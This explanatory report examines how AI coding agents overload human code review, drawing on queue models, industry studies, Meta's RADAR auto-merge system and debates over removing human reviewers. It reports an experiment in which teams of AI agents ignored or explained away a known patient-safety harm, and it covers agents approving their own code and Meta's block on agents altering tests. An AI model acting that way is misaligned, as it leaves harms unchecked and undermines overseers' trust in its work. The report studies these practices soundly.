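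The simplest queue model treats the six reviewers as one very fast reviewer who takes changes in order. It assumes that changes arrive at random moments and that some take much longer to review than others. Let W be the average time from submission to the end of review, in days, and L the average number of changes waiting or under review. A new change finds L others ahead of it on average. Each of them takes 1/μ of a day, and so does the new change, which gives:

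W = (L + 1)/μ

While one change is in the system, λW others arrive behind it. If the queue is neither growing nor shrinking over time, this is also the average number in the system, so L = λW. Putting that into the first equation gives:

W = 1/(μ − λ)

The delay therefore depends on the gap between capacity and arrivals. For the shop, with μ = 30, the results are:

| Changes arriving per day | Utilisation | Average time in the system | Average number in the system |
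|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 1/15 of a day | 1 |
| 24 | 80% | 1/6 of a day | 4 |
| 27 | 90% | 1/3 of a day | 9 |
| 29 | 97% | 1 day | 29 |
| 36 | 120% | keeps growing | grows by 6 a day |

When the number of changes rises from 24 to 29 a day, the workload grows by about a fifth, but the delay becomes six times as long. This happens because changes arrive unevenly. On a quiet day reviewers run out of changes to read, but they can't save the unused time for a busy day. The closer a team is to its limit, the fewer quiet days it has for catching up.

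A more realistic version has six separate reviewers who each need a fifth of a day per change. The average change then takes 0.29 days at 24 arrivals a day and 1.1 days at 29, so the delay still climbs steeply near the limit. Real reviewers also have other work, and many changes come back for a second reading, so the model is more useful for explaining why delays suddenly get worse than for predicting how long a particular team will wait.

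### Five ways to deal with an overload

At 36 changes a day, the shop can let people wait. After 20 working days it would have a backlog of 120 changes, and a new change would wait four days for review. Other changes would alter the shared code in the meantime, so some waiting pull requests would need rework before they could merge. *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay by a software developer, cites a real example, the open-source project OpenClaw, which had more than 2,500 open pull requests. The essay compares extra capacity to a bigger bathtub, which still overflows if the tap stays on.

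Reviewers can also read less carefully. To bring utilisation back to 80%, each of the six would have to handle 7.5 changes a day instead of five, spending a third less time on each.

Skipping review for 12 of the 36 changes would have the same effect on the queue. Public projects that merge some changes unreviewed seem to choose them partly by risk. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, such projects on GitHub merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. For human-written changes, the share ranged only from 8% to 14% across types of work.

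The shop could instead add three reviewers, which would raise capacity to 45 changes a day. But it would have to hire them or move them from other work, and new reviewers take time to become useful.

The remaining option is to submit fewer changes. Harjot Gill, who runs the code-review company CodeRabbit, argues that product managers used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineering time was expensive, and that this filter has gone. His company sponsored a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, which Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*. Half of the respondents said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit sells a product for that bottleneck, so these figures need support from work records.

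### A company that set out to double its output

The most detailed records come from a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

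The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

AI may not account for all of the increase. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. Adoption itself raised output by about 12%, and output kept growing as developers used the tools more. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects, one of them not statistically significant. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

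People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests, even though a target based on the number of pull requests gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. Reviewers therefore had more pull requests to read and more code in each.

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without writing anything stayed at around half.

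These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. The table below applies them to 100 pull requests in early 2025 and the corresponding 310 in April 2026. The results are approximate because the review percentages and the totals may not cover exactly the same months.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
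| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| None | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. People also commented on more pull requests, but mostly because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of time for detailed feedback and to have approved the rest quickly, though in some cases they may have read the code carefully and found nothing to mention.

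The company's 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge, across all merged pull requests, rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and fell again in early 2026. For pull requests on which a person commented, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. The overall figure improved because fewer changes went through close human review and because the company had begun to let AI review and approve some changes automatically.

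A manager who saw only the overall figure could easily conclude that review had become more efficient. Automated review may not make reviewers' work easier. Newman and colleagues found no sign that reviewers at Microsoft who used AI for review had less trouble with the volume of changes.

### What a steady revert rate can show

Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all the company's pull requests than before, and developers' own revert rates didn't rise after they adopted AI. If less human review had let many more serious faults through, reverts should have become more common.

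He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within a week of such a merge, the author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after other merges, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. The researchers found no significant difference between the two increases, and these authors were apparently busier in general.

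This is good evidence against a sudden wave of faults that developers noticed quickly. It is weaker evidence about overall quality, because a revert happens only if someone finds a fault, traces it to a change and decides that undoing it is the best remedy. Suppose the shop merged the bulk-refund screen. Finance might discover the double payments weeks later, and the team would probably correct the retry instead of removing a screen that support staff depended on, which would count as a bug fix rather than a revert. If nobody noticed that large refunds were going out without finance's approval, that fault wouldn't appear in the figures.

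Even if the share of bad changes stays the same, customers encounter more faults as the number of changes grows. If 1% of changes are bad, 100 changes contain one bad change and 310 contain about three. At the company, estimated reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level with AI use, while pull requests rose to 1.8 times.

Even if quality held steady, the study can't show why. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. AI models improved during the same months, so better code could have made up for weaker review. Or human review may never have prevented many reverts, so losing some of it would barely affect the revert rate. The study's records also don't cover outages or how easy the code is to maintain, and a revert rate wouldn't show whether fewer people now understand the code.

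The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with many new projects and no limits on tool spending. Output rose much less in its older code.

### Slower reviews at hundreds of firms

Chen and Stratton used data from customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering work. They revised their paper on 14 November 2026, adding data up to August. Woodruff summarises the new results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). Some of the review figures for the earlier version come from *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article in Pipeline Mag.

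| Change after a firm adopts coding agents | August version: 718 firms, data to March 2026 | November version: 655 firms, data to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Finished tasks | No significant rise | +13.7%, borderline |

A task counts as finished when the firm marks it as resolved in Jira, a program for tracking work, usually after the code goes into use. The August version ruled out a rise of more than 12%, and the new estimate is just above that limit. More capable agents may have helped firms finish more tasks in the later months. But the set of firms also changed, and the two versions may not measure review time in exactly the same way. In both versions, the amount of code grew much faster than the number of finished tasks.

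These firms responded differently from the company that ordered a doubling. Chen and Stratton estimate that the firms spent 22.7% less labour on coding and 43.4% more on review. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. After seeing these results, Woodruff withdrew his claim that most teams respond to a flood of code by approving it without reading it properly. He adds that firms that pay to analyse their engineering are probably more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on outages.

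Part of the difference may come from how much the firms used automated review. Nearly 80% of the firms in the August version had tried it, but according to Pipeline Mag they used it on only 10.8% of their pull requests. The company in the study by He and colleagues used it on about 84%, so it had another way to keep changes moving.

Adding reviewers is also harder than the queue model implies. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, whereas random assignment would have given 17.2%. Woodruff concludes that review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of the system, which a firm can't quickly increase by spending more. If only two of the shop's six reviewers know the payment service, they can review ten payment changes a day between them, however much free time the other four have.

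### Poorer drafts and stricter rules

In the November version, changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the reviews themselves took 58.5% longer. A larger number of pull requests could explain the longer wait, but it doesn't so easily explain the longer reviews. Review labour also grew slightly more than the number of pull requests, so the queue model would predict shorter waits if each change needed only as much work as before. This pattern suggests that each change now takes more effort to review, although the estimates are uncertain and a review can also stall while the reviewer attends to other changes.

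One possible reason is that agents produce poorer drafts. In the August version, the share of pull requests for which reviewers requested changes rose from 13% to 25%, while the size of pull requests didn't change significantly. This increase could overload the shop even if the number of pull requests stayed the same. If 13% of its 24 daily changes come back once, the team has about 27 reviews to do each day. If 25% come back, it has 30, which is its full capacity, and the queue starts to grow uncontrollably. A second reading is usually quicker than the first, so the real effect would be smaller.

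The evidence from the company that ordered output to be doubled is less clear. He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. After the order, the AI-written ones took about 20% longer from first human review to merge and drew about 9% more human comments, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision, as poor drafts normally would. Reviewers may have needed more time to understand the code, even if it didn't need more correction. Or busy reviewers may have let through weak code that they would once have sent back.

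Stricter approval rules could produce the same figures even if drafts were as good as before. A junior engineer interviewed by Chen and Stratton described a company that had outages caused by AI-generated code and then required a senior engineer to approve all such code. On this engineer's project, only one person could give that approval, and that person looked at the work about once a week.

A rule that only senior reviewers may approve agents' changes leaves less review capacity for the kind of change that is growing in number. Suppose agents write 12 of the shop's 24 daily changes and two of its six reviewers are senior. Those two can review ten changes a day, so their backlog grows by two daily, while the other four have room for 20 changes and receive 12. Overall utilisation is still 80%, so the average would not show the backlog.

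The evidence for poorer drafts is currently stronger, because the data on requested changes come from hundreds of firms, while the account of the approval rule comes from one of 21 interviews. But a firm that distrusts agents' code will also ask for more corrections, so the rise in requested changes doesn't measure quality alone. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having the same reviewers judge changes from before and after a firm adopted agents, without telling them when each was written.

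If poor drafts are the main cause of the review backlog, a team gains most by improving them before review, by running automatic checks and having authors read their agent's work. Woodruff recommends generating half as much code and limiting the size of each change. If an approval rule is the main cause, the team could train more people to give that approval or apply the rule only to risky code.

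### How much faster review would help

Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. According to Woodruff, in their model software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341.4%. The model assumes that review is the main constraint, so these projections show how much depends on that assumption more than what will happen. Woodruff worries that such a large potential gain will push managers to make review look faster by letting more changes through unread.

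Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar loss between writing code and releasing it among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many developers who seem not to use AI use it privately. The table gives the combined effect of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

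| Activity per developer | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the work that people still have to do, such as reviewing pull requests and preparing releases. They estimate how well extra AI output can replace that work using the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if it can't replace any and grows as replacement gets easier. Their estimate is 0.25. In a simplified version of their model, where AI output X and human effort H matter equally and both start at 1, this gives a final output of:

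Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, Y rises to 1.24. Even with unlimited AI output, Y can't exceed 1.26. Nearly tripling AI output therefore produces almost all the possible gain, and any further gain has to come from the human side.

However, the steepest fall, from 17.3 times as many lines to 2.8 times as many commits, happens before a reviewer sees anything, so the figures don't show that code review causes most of the loss. Some of those lines may be wordier code for the same task, or code that the developer threw away. In a post about the paper, also titled *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a blogger objects that software development isn't a production line and that a single commit often changes 50 files. The number of projects is an especially doubtful stage in such a line, since a developer can do much more useful work without joining another project.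 The blogger still finds the production-line idea helpful for showing where people hold up the process.

Steps other than review can also delay a change. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* lists product decisions, testing, legal compliance and release procedures. It cites data from CircleCI, a continuous-integration company, on 28 million automated runs. Activity rose sharply on developers' separate copies of the code but was flat or falling on the shared version. Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slows her team any more, and that verification, code review and security now do. A team that doubled its review capacity might therefore find the same changes waiting for a security check.

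More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software either. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in some marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them. A growing share of new apps has hardly any users. The apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, such as the shop's refund screen, whose users are already waiting for it.

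## Automated reviewers and sorting changes by risk

A team with too few reviewers can have software do some of the reviewing. It can also exempt certain changes from human review, as Meta has done with hundreds of thousands of them.

### How an automated reviewer works

The simplest automated reviewers give a language model the changed lines and post its answer as comments. Newer ones are agents that can open related files, run tools and check a suspected problem before reporting it.

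Anthropic released one of these, called Code Review, in March 2026. It starts when someone opens a pull request, and InfoQ (2026) describes what happens next:

1. Several agents search the change for possible bugs at the same time. A large or complex pull request gets more agents than a small one.
2. The agents check the findings to remove false alarms.
3. They rank the remaining findings by severity.
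4. They post a summary and attach comments to the lines concerned.

The process takes about 20 minutes on average. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Ship*, each finding describes the problem, what triggers it and how to fix it. A label separates important faults from minor ones and from faults that were already in the code. Teams can change what the reviewer flags by editing an instructions file.

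On the bulk-refund change, a comment might read, "Staff see a success message when the card company refuses a refund. Mark the order as failed." An automated reviewer could find this fault (b) by reading the code. It could find fault (d), the missing finance approval, only if somebody had written down the rule requiring it where the reviewer looks.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) explains that the company built the tool because its code output per engineer had tripled in a year and many customers said their pull requests got a quick skim. Anthropic reports that the share of its own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted the system. That figure doesn't show how many of the comments were right.

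*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) examined 3,109 agent-written pull requests with review comments. When AI reviewers worked without people, they only commented and left the decision to someone else. Some companies have since gone further. For example, the company that ordered a doubling of output lets AI approve some changes.

### How useful the comments are

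Authors act on AI comments much less often than on human ones. In the 300 GitHub projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, authors adopted 16.6% of agents' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of people's. Over 95% of the agents' comments proposed an improvement or pointed out a defect, while people also asked questions, discussed tests and explained how things worked. At least 85% of the conversations that agents started ended after the first comment. The agents' suggestions that authors adopted increased the size and complexity of the code more than people's did.

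Authors probably ignored some good advice among the other 83% of suggestions, since they can ignore a program without offending anyone. A reviewer that comments a lot can also be useful even if authors adopt only a small share of its suggestions. If an agent makes 100 suggestions and a colleague makes 20, these rates give about 17 adopted suggestions from the agent and 11 from the colleague. But the author also has to read the agent's 83 unused suggestions. The data end in November 2025, so current reviewers may do better.

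Chowdhury and Ferdous found that 45.2% of pull requests with comments only from automated reviewers were merged, compared with 68.4% of those with comments only from people. Human attention may explain much of this gap, since a change that no person comments on may be one that nobody wants. The researchers attribute the gap to noise. In most of the 98 abandoned pull requests that only automated reviewers had commented on, fewer than a third of the comments raised a serious issue. But the researchers didn't measure noise in the merged pull requests, so they can't show that it caused the gap. Some of the automated reviewers were bots for the static analyser Semgrep, so the results aren't only about language models.

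In Newman and colleagues' survey of developers at Microsoft, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had lowered it. AI had made reviews faster for 68% and slower for 11%. The most common use was understanding a pull request, reported by 79% of users. Only 23% let AI post its comments automatically, without editing them.

Yet people who used AI for review had slightly more trouble with the number of pull requests than those who didn't. The researchers think a heavy load probably drives people to use AI, so the finding doesn't prove that the tools are useless. The survey can't distinguish a reviewer who would be hopelessly behind without AI from one whom AI doesn't help. The result does count against the idea that a company can solve its review shortage just by turning on an automated reviewer, because 93% of respondents had already seen such a tool comment on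 pull requests they reviewed.

The complaints suggest that problems with AI comments take up saved time. Among respondents, 54% said the comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 53% found them too long or complex that often. Checking whether a comment is valid also takes time, and 89% of those who saw AI comments on pull requests had done this. In addition, 46% worried at least half the time that relying on the comments had made their own review insufficient.

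### Faster decisions in 207 projects

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects, covering May 2022 to February 2026. They divided each project's history into a period with no generative AI reviewers, one that began with the first simple language-model reviewer, and one that began with the first agent.

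Most of the projects reached decisions faster in the agent period. In the 46% that had introduced AI reviewers gradually, review time fell from 8.5 to 6 days per thousand changed lines. In the 32% that had used few AI reviewers until agents arrived and then adopted them quickly, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9 days. The remaining projects had relied heavily on AI since the language-model period and did not get significantly faster.

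Review time per thousand lines depends on the size of the changes as well as the speed of the reviewers. If a review takes two days whether the change has 500 lines or 1,000, the larger change takes half as long per thousand lines. In the two groups that got faster, reviews involving agents tended to cover larger changes, so the figures may overstate the gain.

Quality did not improve by the researchers' measure. They looked for six warning signs, such as an empty description, more than 500 changed lines, or a wait of over two days. Across the two AI periods, 69% to 76% of pull requests reviewed only by people had at least one sign, compared with 78% to 94% of those with an AI reviewer.

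Most of that difference comes from a single sign, which applies when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. The concern is that one reviewer brings only one perspective. But the sign was designed for human reviewers, and an automated reviewer that runs on every pull request always triggers it. The other signs didn't show the same increase, and long waits became less common. Nobody counted the faults that reached users, so the study gives no evidence that AI review improves quality and only weak evidence that it does harm.

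People's behavior in the fastest reviews is a better reason for concern. In 75% to 95% of them, an agent inspected the change and posted a summary, and a person then replied with one short comment. One reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the fix was merged.

### How Meta merges changes without a human reviewer

Meta's system RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) decides which changes can skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains why the company built it. In one year, the average number of lines changed per merged human-authored change rose by 105.9%, and changes per developer rose by 51%. Meta attributes more than 80% of the increase in changes per developer to agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands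 of changes waiting.

RADAR first identifies the source of each change, because the source determines which requirements apply:

| Source of the change | Main requirement | Risk-score limit |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed transformation, such as reordering import statements | People approve the transformation once | None |
| A bulk edit that AI generates | People approve the setup in advance | Usually the safest 20% of changes |
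| A prewritten agent task without special approval | A clean record over 60 days and a daily limit | Safest 20% |
| A prewritten agent task on an approved list | The same, with a higher daily limit possible | Safest 50% |
| A person | A suitable job and a team that is on call for problems | Safest 5% |

A clean record means no production incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people and enough merged changes to judge. Daily limits for agent tasks range from 10 to 2,000 changes. Meta permanently blocks tasks that have caused incidents. It also permanently blocks tasks with "test" in their names, so that agents don't alter tests unsupervised.

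Fixed transformations skip the AI review below, because they make the same kind of edit every time. Everything else has to pass each of these steps, and a failure at any of them sends the change to a human reviewer:

1. **Fixed rules.** RADAR rejects changes to open-source code, to code covered by the US law on financial reporting, and to code that requires extra reviews. For changes by people, it also rejects drafts and changes that contain certain files or phrases.
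2. **Risk score.** A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. RADAR compares the score with the limit in the table.
3. **AI review.** A language model reads the code and looks for signs of safety, such as the removal of unused code, and signs of risk, such as a logic error or a security flaw. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that the change is safe. A single sign of risk is enough to fail it.
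4. **Final checks.** The automatic builds and tests must give acceptable results.
5. **Merge.** An agent's change merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human author can merge at once and get a colleague's review afterwards. If the change also passes a stricter test, RADAR waives that later review.

Each part of Meta can set its own limits. One has effectively switched off the risk score for changes by bots and relies on the AI review instead.

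The bulk-refund change would probably need a person's review under these rules. It adds a new way to pay out money, and Meta might well class the payment code as relevant to financial reporting. RADAR can handle so many changes because they are typically much more routine than this one.

### What RADAR's results can show

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. On its busiest days it reviewed 25,000. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the incident rate.

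These rates can't show that RADAR reviews better than people do, because RADAR picks the safest changes, which would cause fewer incidents whoever reviewed them, and leaves the rest to people. The rates also cover all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't merge. If some of those were never merged by anyone, they couldn't have caused an incident, which would make the rates look lower.

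Meta's own example of the risk score shows how large the effect of selection can be. The model can flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose Meta has 10,000 changes and 50 of them would cause an incident:

| | Changes | Would cause an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 20 | 0.22% |
| All | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |

Before any review, the unflagged changes have less than a thirteenth of the flagged changes' incident rate. That gap would remain if Meta merged all 9,000 unflagged changes unread and reviewers found no faults in the 1,000 flagged ones. RADAR combines the score with fixed rules, stricter limits and an AI review, so a ratio of 50 is not surprising.

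In this example, the model doesn't flag 20 of the 50 harmful changes (40%), so other checks have to find them. Of the 1,000 changes it does flag, 970 are harmless, which makes it hard for the people reviewing them to stay alert.

A fair test would take changes that RADAR is ready to merge, send a random half to human reviewers, and compare incidents between the two halves. The closest evidence in the paper is a footnote about experts who examined the incidents. It appears to mean that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. That supports Meta's policy, but the experts were judging after the fact and may have underestimated what a careful reviewer would have noticed.

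Meta also relaxed its limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues write that safety did not suffer, but they do not report separate incident rates for before and after the limit was relaxed, and other parts of the system were changing at the same time.

The paper reports that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so this figure must be a ratio of some kind. If human-reviewed changes took 330% longer than RADAR's, they took 4.3 times as long, and the reduction was about 77%. If they took 3.3 times as long, the reduction was about 70%. The time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%. Selection also affects these figures, since simple changes usually close faster whoever reviews them.

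### Sorting by risk without Meta's records

Most companies lack the incident records to train a model like Meta's. In the survey of engineers and engineering leaders that Kerner reports, only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach customers, and 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look.

A simpler method is to sort changes by the damage a mistake could do. Harjot Gill of CodeRabbit would send any change to payment logic, access rights, database structure or shared interfaces to an engineer who owns that area, regardless of who wrote the change. At CodeRabbit, most low-risk changes go out without human review. The company records the defects that each engineer introduces, and anyone who releases risky changes without asking for a review loses the freedom to skip reviews until their record improves. Under Gill's rule, the refund change would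 go to the owner of the payment service. A score based on past incidents might have missed it if the shop had never had an incident with refunds.

Teams can now buy tools that apply such rules. Anthropic launched a beta version of Claude Ship in November 2026. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) presents it as an attempt to shorten the review queue. It combines Code Review with an agent that repairs pull requests and another that approves them, which Pogorelec (2026) describes in the headline *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*. The repair agent responds to comments, failed checks and conflicts with other changes, and Anthropic designed it to leave approval and merging to the team. The approval agent follows a policy that the team writes in a file. The policy can let the agent approve routine changes and require named people for riskier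 ones.

Anthropic advises teams to have the approval agent post its decisions without approving anything at first, and to let it approve changes once its decisions match the reviewers'. The overall rate of agreement can be misleading, because if reviewers approve 95 changes out of 100, an agent that approves everything agrees with them 95% of the time. A more useful measure is how many of the five rejected changes the agent would have approved.

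### When the same model writes and reviews

In the survey Kerner reports, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. Zhong and colleagues found the same practice in public projects. Agents reviewed agent-written code in 928 of the conversations they studied, and in 872 of these (94%) the agent was reviewing its own work.

This is risky because a model that made a mistake may not recognise it as one. A second copy of the model, asked to review the shop's retry, may also assume that no reply from the card company means no payment, and find nothing wrong. The second copy has the advantage of starting a new session without the reasoning that led to the mistake, but it learned from the same training data as the first.

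A second automated reviewer helps less if it tends to miss the same faults as the first. Suppose, for illustration, that the first reviewer misses 20 faults out of 100. If the second also misses a fifth of the faults, independently of the first, the two together miss only 4. Now suppose the second reviewer is a copy of the first, and the model always misses 10 of those 20 faults. The first reviewer missed the other 10 by chance, and the copy would catch about nine of them. Together they miss about 11, and adding more copies would not bring that below 10.

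None of these surveys measured how large the shared part is for real models. Some developers told Newman and colleagues that extra agents sometimes found the same issues again. Still, using several agents or passes was among the highest-rated ways to improve AI review at Microsoft, so repeated checks seem to find something new often enough to be worthwhile.

A model from another company probably has somewhat different blind spots, though it may have been trained on much of the same public code. The blind spots of tests and static analysis differ more, because these checks don't depend on a model's output during review.

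### Teams of agents and diffusion of responsibility

Reviewers can also fail because each one leaves the problem to somebody else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have long studied it in bystanders who don't help in an emergency. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in teams of AI agents.

In one experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The researchers made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 at $4,000 each. With the other 73 patients at $500 each, the average cost was at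 least $1,445.

In some runs, a single agent worked alone. In others, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that used the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, and one and five points with two less capable models. On another task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models.

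The run transcripts help explain the gap. Team members were less likely to test the complete program, so they often didn't see the harm. When they did see it, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job. To some extent they were following instructions, because each agent had a narrow task and developers train agents to stay within their assigned tasks.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having coders review each other, and having the manager review everything. They then repeated all three setups with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat brought only partial improvement, with two of the models.

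Naming one agent as safety lead worked better. This agent was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. In the sepsis task, the most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, which the manager wrote before the work was divided. With both, teams performed about as safely as a single agent.

The experiment measured how teams trade safety against cost, not how well they find ordinary bugs, and it didn't test teams that mix models. But the same thing could easily happen with the refund change. If one agent checks the screen and another checks the payment service, each can approve its part while neither checks how much money the customer receives. The shop could make one agent, or preferably a person, responsible for the whole refund, with the authority to stop the release.

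### The dispute over ending human review

Some developers want to remove people from code review altogether. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." They also cite Martin Monperrus's 2026 paper *The End of Code Review*.

OpenAI's team makes human review optional in its project, which has no handwritten code. As Lopopolo describes it, Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and responds to their comments until they all approve. It often merges the change itself and is supposed to involve a person only when a decision needs human judgement. The project has few merge gates that can delay a change, because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive".

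By contrast, guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the open-source project Debian require human review of every pull request. Newman and colleagues say the two groups cite security and the need for a person to be responsible.

The case for ending human review is strongest where review has already become a formality. At the company that doubled its output, many changes were approved without comment. If the reviewers hadn't read the code, their approval delayed the changes and gave false reassurance. An engineer might prevent more faults by spending the time on a better test or linter rule, which would then check every later change.

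Defenders of human review can reply that people know things the agents don't, such as the shop's unwritten finance rule. People who stop reading the code also gradually lose the understanding they need when something breaks. Several of the Microsoft interviewees were reluctant to automate review fully for this reason. But merely requiring people to click "approve" wouldn't preserve that understanding. Newman and colleagues cite researchers who warn that "oversight degrades the overseer" and want tools that make reviewers engage critically with what they approve.

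Much of the disagreement comes down to what a mistake costs. Let p be the chance that a change has a serious fault, d the chance that a reviewer finds it, C the damage if it reaches users, and R the cost of the review, including the delay. Review saves more than it costs if:

p × d × C > R

Suppose 2% of changes have a serious fault, reviewers find half of those faults, and a review costs 50 euros. In an internal tool where a fault does 1,000 euros of damage, review prevents 10 euros of damage per change on average, so it isn't worth the cost. In the shop's payment service, where a fault might do 50,000 euros of damage, review prevents 500 euros per change and is clearly worth it. The formula leaves out what reviewers learn, so it somewhat understates the value of review in both cases.

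By this standard, OpenAI's policy makes sense because the product was still an internal beta and the team could correct faults quickly. Lopopolo warns that the agents' independence depends on how the project is built and that other teams shouldn't expect the same without similar investment. StrongDM's ban is harder to defend as a general rule, because it prevents careful reading even when the effort is small compared with the damage a fault could do. Requiring a person to read every change has the opposite weakness, since it uses limited attention on trivial changes such as reordered import statements.

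The evidence from Meta is weak, but it supports merging without human review when changes are repetitive, have a good record and are easy to undo. Refunds are not easy to undo. The shop could revert the new screen within minutes of discovering the double payments, but it would still have to ask its customers for the money back.

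## Rules on who may approve a change and who answers for it

Because the shop can't easily take back a refund, it would want someone who understands payments to approve the new screen before release, and a record of who approved it in case something went wrong.

### How code-hosting sites enforce approval

On sites such as GitHub and GitLab, teams keep the shared code on a main branch, and developers work on their own branches. An administrator can protect the main branch so that the site refuses any change that doesn't meet the team's rules. On GitHub, requiring every change to arrive as a pull request doesn't by itself require anyone to approve it. The team sets the number of required approvals separately.

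A team can also name owners for parts of the code. On GitHub it lists them in a file called CODEOWNERS, and the site asks them to review any pull request that touches their files. The shop's file might contain these lines:

```
/screens/     @shop/web-team
/payments/    @shop/payments-team @shop/finance-systems
```

If the shop makes owner approval compulsory, one approval from either of the two teams on the second line is enough. A payments engineer could therefore approve bulk refunds without anyone from finance seeing them. GitHub (2025) introduced a stricter rule that lets a team require a set number of approvals from particular teams for chosen files. The shop could require one approval from each of the two teams. Someone who knows that finance must approve refunds above 1,000 euros would then have to look at the change, so the shop would have a good chance of noticing fault (d).

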